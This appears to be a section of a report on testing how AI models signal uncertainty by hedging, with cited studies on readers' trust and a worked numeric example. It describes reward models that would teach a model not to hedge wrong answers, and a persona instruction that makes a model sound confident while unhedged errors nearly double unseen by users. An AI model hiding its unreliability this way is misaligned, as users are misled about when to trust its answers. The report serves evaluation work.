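The test needs both right and wrong answers. Let $c$ be the drop in score when a right answer is hedged, and $s$ the rise when a wrong one is hedged. The developer can then work out, before training, the threshold that the model would learn from the rewards. If hedged wrong answers score lower than plain ones, as they did with Fein and colleagues' reward models, $s$ is negative and the model would learn not to hedge.

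The same pairs can show how a hedge affects readers, as long as the hedge is the only difference within each pair. Kim and colleagues' hedges replaced the opening "Yes" or "No", so their answers differed in more than the hedge.

It also matters whether readers rate how confident the paired answers sound or how likely they are to be right. In *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration*, adding hedges to wrong placements lowered ratings of how confident the AI sounded by 50 points out of 100, but lowered people's estimates that the placement was right by only 17 points and acceptance by 25 percentage points. A test that measured tone alone would have greatly overstated how much the hedges changed people's judgement.

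### Using fresh human readers

People's past experience with an assistant can influence how they respond to it in a test. Zhou and colleagues showed how strong this effect can be with a game in which an AI called Marvin answered 50 difficult questions about capital cities. Players gained a point for relying on a right answer, lost one for relying on a wrong answer, and scored nothing for choosing to look the answer up. After each round, they found out whether they had chosen well.

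In one group of 25 people, Marvin expressed certainty in five wrong answers during the first 20 rounds. In another group, it hedged five right answers. For the last 30 rounds, its expressed confidence matched its accuracy in both groups. In those rounds, the players who had seen overconfident errors made good choices 86% of the time, compared with 98% for those who had seen needless hedges.

The overconfident errors also made players rely more on hedged answers, 9% of the time compared with 3% in the control group, although every hedged answer they saw was wrong. The groups were small, and the researchers excluded the worst-performing fifth of participants to remove careless ones. Li and Steyvers found that people could adapt fully to an overconfident AI, but that AI's bias stayed constant, whereas Marvin's changed.

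If a developer tests new wording only on regular users, the results may reflect what those users remember of the old wording. Testing readers who had no part in the training or earlier tests reduces this problem, and these readers are also the best check on a simulated reader. They should accept or reject the answers as well as rate them. A later test with regular users can show whether the signal still works once people are used to it.

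### Checking again after a new persona or instruction

A model can pass all these tests and then behave differently in a product. Companies that build products on a model often give it standing instructions about its character and tone. *MetaFaith* (2025), a study of prompts for expressing uncertainty, includes one that gives the assistant "a shy and bashful personality" and asks for caution and humility. Ulmer and colleagues' role-playing tests showed how much a change of persona can matter.

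Suppose a model gives 70 right answers and 30 wrong ones, and hedges 10 of the right ones and 20 of the wrong ones. Of the 70 answers it doesn't hedge, 10 are wrong (14%). An operator then tells it to sound confident, and it hedges only 2 right answers and 5 wrong ones. Now 25 of its 93 unhedged answers are wrong (27%). The model still gets 70 answers right, and its few remaining hedges are slightly more likely to mark errors (71% against 67%). But the error rate among unhedged answers has nearly doubled, and users can't see the change.

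Checking only the hedged answers would miss this, so the developer or operator should run the same questions before and after each change and compare the accuracy of the plain answers too.
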